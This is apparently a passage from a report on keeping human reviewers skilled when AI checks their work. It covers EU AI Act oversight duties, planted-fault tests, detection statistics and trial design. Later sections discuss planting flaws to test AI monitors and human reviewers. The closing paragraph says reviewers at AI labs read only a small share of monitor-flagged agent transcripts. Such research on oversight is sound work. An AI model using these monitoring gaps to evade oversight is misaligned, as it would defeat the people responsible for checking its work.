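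Deployers have the more direct duty regarding skill. *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires them to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the necessary support. But deployers remain free to organise their own staff and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Neither article defines the necessary competence or specifies how often overseers must practise. Gan and Gan note that the act also doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. A deployer whose overseers had forgotten how to do their job would arguably breach Article 26, because they would no longer be competent, but the text sets no test for deciding when this has happened.

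The act does allow practice routing. Article 14 lets providers identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. The provider of an X-ray model could therefore require regular unaided reading in its instructions. It might hesitate, because this would make its product more expensive to use.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on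 AI has been published*. These uses include hiring. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 26*.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. In any case, knowing how AI systems work is different from being able to read an X-ray or judge a code change without their help.

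The software desk probably falls outside the high-risk rules if it reviews ordinary billing code. National law or an agreement between employers and unions could still set a stricter requirement, because a provision of the act allows both to give workers more protection when employers use AI (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Reviewers worried about losing their skills could try to negotiate practice time in such an agreement, although it is unclear whether the provision would cover a right to practise.

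## Testing whether the practice works

The company has a plan for its 50 daily practice cases, but no evidence yet that the cases keep its reviewers able to catch unsafe changes. Its software counts the changes each reviewer judges, and its managers know how much training everyone has done, but neither figure measures how well reviewers catch unsafe changes without help.

### Records that don't measure skill

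Approval counts don't show whether people are reviewing carefully, because a reviewer who approves 200 changes in a month without reading them has the same count as one who spends 15 minutes on each. A more useful test compares how often people overrule the model with how often the model is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. If a model errs 1% of the time, a person who accepts 1,000 verdicts in a row has let about ten mistakes through. Even a person who overrules 1% of verdicts, however, may be overruling the wrong ones.

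Training hours have a similar weakness, because two people can take the same course and learn different amounts. Accuracy with the AI's help can be even more misleading. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation that caught the most errors with its checker caught the fewest when the checker failed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people later did worse without AI than their performance with it had suggested. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute when they later worked without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more often.

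Reviewers' confidence can't replace a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

### Testing people with and without the checker

Gan and Gan's protocol starts with code changes that the reviewers have never seen and whose right answers have been independently established. Real faults are rare, so the company can plant known ones in changes it has already verified. The planted faults should be the kind the company needs people to catch, in the kind of code where the model is most likely to fail.

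Reviewers judge some of these changes alone and others with the checker's help. The company records detections, false alarms and the time taken, and converts the detection and false-alarm rates into the sensitivity measure $d'$. It also scores the checker alone on the same changes. When the reviewers and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squares of their separate $d'$ scores add up to the square of their combined score, so the company can compare all three. The table uses Gan and Gan's middle checker, with a 5% false-alarm rate throughout, and adds an invented case in which people use the checker badly.

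| | Errors detected | $d'$ | $d'^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 50.0% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Both, if reviewers use the checker's evidence fully | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |
| Both, in the invented case | 83.0% | 2.60 | 6.76 |

In the invented case, the checker adds 4.05 to the reviewers' score instead of 6.25. The reviewers may trust it too much, or they may rely on the same evidence it does. A checker that gives only a pass or fail will also add less than its full score, because people can't see its confidence level.

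Cases that the checker gets wrong help separate these explanations. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study that tested radiologists on 60 mammograms, including 14 AI false negatives and 14 AI false positives. Where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working alone had 32% higher sensitivity than those using the AI. Similarly, if the desk's reviewers catch a fault alone but miss it after seeing the model approve the change, they are trusting the model too much. If they miss it either way, they probably lack the skill, and practice may help.

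The company should keep scoring the checker on fresh cases from current work, because it could get worse while still appearing to run normally. If its $d'$ fell from 2.5 to 1.5, it would catch about 44% of errors instead of 80%. From then on, the reviewers' unaided skill would matter even without an outage.

The gap between aided and unaided scores can widen without anyone losing skill, so it does not measure skill loss. This would happen if a better model raised aided detection from 91% to 99% while unaided detection stayed at 50%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) therefore separates a tool's current benefit from its lasting effect on people. Measuring the lasting effect requires a later unaided test on new cases.

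Repeated unaided tests also let the company estimate how fast skill fades. Let $y_t$ be a reviewer's squared $d'$ in period $t$, minus the squared $d'$ of untrained people. Gan and Gan write

$$y_{t+1}=q\,y_t+u_t$$

where $q$ is the fraction of skill that survives and $u_t$ is what practice and training add. The company can estimate both from test scores and practice records. Chance makes this harder, because a reviewer who scores well through luck will usually do worse next time, which looks like forgetting. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test into two halves and use one half's score as a statistical instrument for the other, which removes the bias from luck.

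### Planting errors in live work

Planted errors in ordinary work come closer to measuring how reviewers usually perform than a scheduled test does, because a scheduled test shows what they can do when they know they are being tested. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It notes that US regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

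This share measures the safety of the whole arrangement, not just the reviewers' skill. Suppose the company plants 100 faults among all its changes. The model rejects 80, approves 15 and defers five to reviewers, who catch four. The arrangement has caught 84% of the faults, but the reviewers saw only five of them. To measure the reviewers' skill, the company has to send them more planted faults directly.

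Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted-flaw tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers who know that the company plants flaws may search harder.

### How little a small test can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of the detection rate is 75%, but chance could easily have moved the score by several errors. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

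$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p=0.75$, $n=20$ and $z=1.96$. The interval runs from 53% to 89%. A more cautious method gives 51% to 91%. The reviewer might therefore miss nearly half of such errors or only about one in ten.

| Errors caught | 95% interval | Reviewing time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | 5 hours |
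| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% | 25 hours |
| 150 of 200 | 69% to 80% | 50 hours |

If the same reviewer caught 12 of 20 in the next test, their score would be 15 percentage points lower, but the true change in their detection rate could be anything from a loss of about 44 points to a gain of about 14. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a minor step, but a reviewer who catches 75% of errors will miss one in four, so a single miss is poor evidence that they need retraining.

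A test also needs enough sound changes to estimate the false alarm rate. One false alarm in 20 sound changes is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 24%. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes would estimate $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25 for reviewers who catch half of the errors. Using 400 sound changes instead would reduce the standard error to 0.16, but one reviewer would need 125 hours to judge all 500 changes.

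Pooling scores requires less testing. If the six reviewers together caught 90 of 120 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 67% and 82%. The company would know more about the team's average but not much more about each person. All these intervals assume that the errors are independent tests, so 20 versions of the same rounding error would reveal much less than 20 different errors.

At the plan's rate of three planted faults a day, each reviewer would get 20 faults in about eight weeks. The company could use those results to watch for large problems, and could run longer tests once or twice a year.

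### Signs that practice routing is failing

Practice can fail even when everybody meets the quota. The company can look for the following signs.

| What goes wrong | What the company would see |
|---|---|
| Reviewers secretly use AI | At their desks, they do better than in supervised tests on changes the model gets right, but worse on changes it gets wrong |
| Trivial cases fill the quota | Reviews take far less than 15 minutes and practice scores are nearly perfect, but scores on representative tests don't improve |
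| Feedback never arrives | Many practice cases have no confirmed answer after a month, and reviewers repeat the same mistakes |
| Practice adds fatigue | Reviewers make more mistakes on deferred changes after a practice session than before it, and recover by the next morning |
| Reviewers recognise planted errors | They catch far more planted errors than real ones from the archive, and their score drops when the company plants a new kind |
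| People get better at the task but not at detecting errors | They write and repair code better, but their $d'$ for faults in other people's changes stays the same |

Secret AI use is easy to miss because it raises most practice scores. Suppose that in a supervised test a reviewer catches 75% of the faults the model once approved, but at their desk they catch only 20% of similar faults. The most likely explanation is that they are copying a model's verdicts at their desk. This comparison can reveal copying only if the reviewer's private assistant makes mistakes similar to those of the model that approved the faults.

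The company can test whether planted errors have become recognisable by asking reviewers afterwards which changes they thought were artificial. If they guess better than chance, their score partly measures their ability to tell which changes were planted. Linking pay to the score would give them another reason to learn what planted errors look like.

If overseers get better at the task but not at detecting problems, they need a different kind of practice. For example, reviewers who spend their practice time rewriting faulty code may need more code changes in which they first have to decide whether anything is wrong.

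### A trial to compare the options

Even good monitoring can't show what would have happened without the programme. A new model, a busy season or a change in the code could raise or lower everyone's scores. To separate these effects from the effect of practice, researchers could randomly assign experienced reviewers to one of three groups for a year:

- Reviewers on ordinary deferral judge only the changes that the usual rule sends them.
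- Reviewers on live practice also judge routine changes for about two hours a day, with an AI backstop.
- Reviewers on simulator practice judge the same deferred changes and spend the same two hours in a simulator.

The ordinary group would spend those two hours on work that involves no code review. The two practice groups should get equally prompt and detailed feedback, because otherwise the trial might measure the value of feedback instead of the difference between live and simulated work.

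Everyone would take an unaided test at the start and after three, six and 12 months. Each test would contain 20 faulty changes and 20 sound ones. Judging them would take about ten hours, spread over several days in a supervised room. Different reviewers should get different sets of changes at each date, so that an easy set in month six doesn't look like an improvement. The researchers should withhold the answers until the trial ends. They could also have some reviewers in each group skip the tests at three and six months, an idea adapted from Trattner, to see whether the tests themselves maintain skill.

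The main result would be the detection rate after 12 months, reported with the false-alarm rate. The researchers should also record how long reviews take, whether reviewers can explain and repair the faults, and how many mistakes they make on live changes. Criticism of the Polish colonoscopy study shows why these other measures matter. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Two other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

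The trial would need far more than six reviewers. Suppose the smallest difference worth acting on is 10 percentage points, reviewers catch about 70% of faults on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Scores on a 20-fault test then have a variance of about 0.02. The number of reviewers needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(2.39+0.84)^2\times 0.02}{0.10^2}\approx 42$$

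The 2.39 adjusts for making three comparisons between groups, and the 0.84 gives each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. If a fifth of reviewers dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 53 per group, or 159 in total. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many reviewers. With only two people per group, the software company could not estimate a difference even to within 28 points, so several companies would have to run the trial together.

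If reviewers who struggle with live practice drop out, the results of those who remain will make the programme look more effective than it is. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, three of the seven less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Researchers evaluating the programme should try to test everyone who started, compare people in their original groups, and check how different assumptions about the missing scores would affect the conclusion.

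### What each result would mean

The researchers should decide before the trial how to act on each result.

| Result after 12 months | Option it favours |
|---|---|
| All three groups stay above the required level, with no worthwhile difference between them | Ordinary deferral, because practice adds cost without a useful gain |
| Both practice groups clearly beat ordinary deferral and perform about equally well | The simulator, unless it costs more than live practice and the errors that come with it |
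| Live practice clearly beats the simulator | Live practice, if the extra skill is worth the added errors and delay |
| The simulator clearly beats live practice | The simulator |
| All three groups fall below the required level | None of them as designed; the company needs different practice or another safeguard |

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two groups performed equally well, because the trial may have been too small. Trattner recommends setting a margin in advance and requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall inside it. Suppose 42 people per group complete the trial, and detection after 12 months is 76% with live practice, 74% with the simulator and 63% with ordinary deferral. The 90% interval for live practice minus the simulator runs from about −3 to +7 points, which is inside a margin of 10 points, so the two are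 equivalent for this purpose. Live practice beats ordinary deferral by 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 19.

The earlier tests would show how any decline progressed. If the ordinary group lost skill by month three and then levelled off, its deferred changes may be enough to maintain that lower level. If its skill were still falling at month 12, a one-year trial would understate the eventual benefit of practice.

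### When to stop a programme

A company should pause live practice as soon as wrong verdicts cause more harm than it agreed to accept, or tired reviewers start making more mistakes on deferred changes. It shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test.

Lack of benefit takes longer to establish. If the confidence interval at six months rules out a worthwhile gain, the company can stop or redesign the programme. It should normally wait until month 12 to declare success, because an early gain may fade. Testing for significance on three dates, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, can raise the total risk to as much as 14%, so early decisions need a stricter threshold.

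The company should also end practice if reviewers stay above the required level without it, or if the company no longer needs their skill. It should keep testing reviewers for a while after practice ends, because their skill may decline only later.

### Trials finished or under way

No published trial appears to have compared these three options. The Norwegian trial is probably the closest finished study of professionals using modern AI, but it assigned no one extra practice. Gan and Gan propose a trial that introduces a checker to teams in random order and separately randomises a training programme to test whether training can replace the lost practice. They have not reported running it.

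A study registered with ISRCTN, a registry of clinical research, asks clinicians to read wrist X-rays alone and then look at them again with an AI's output. An ethics committee approved it in December 2025. The study can show how the AI changes clinicians' answers, but not whether regular unaided practice maintains their skill.

Companies that develop AI have tested their automated monitors more thoroughly than the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run a comparable test of the human reviewers or published the results. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that the monitors flag.
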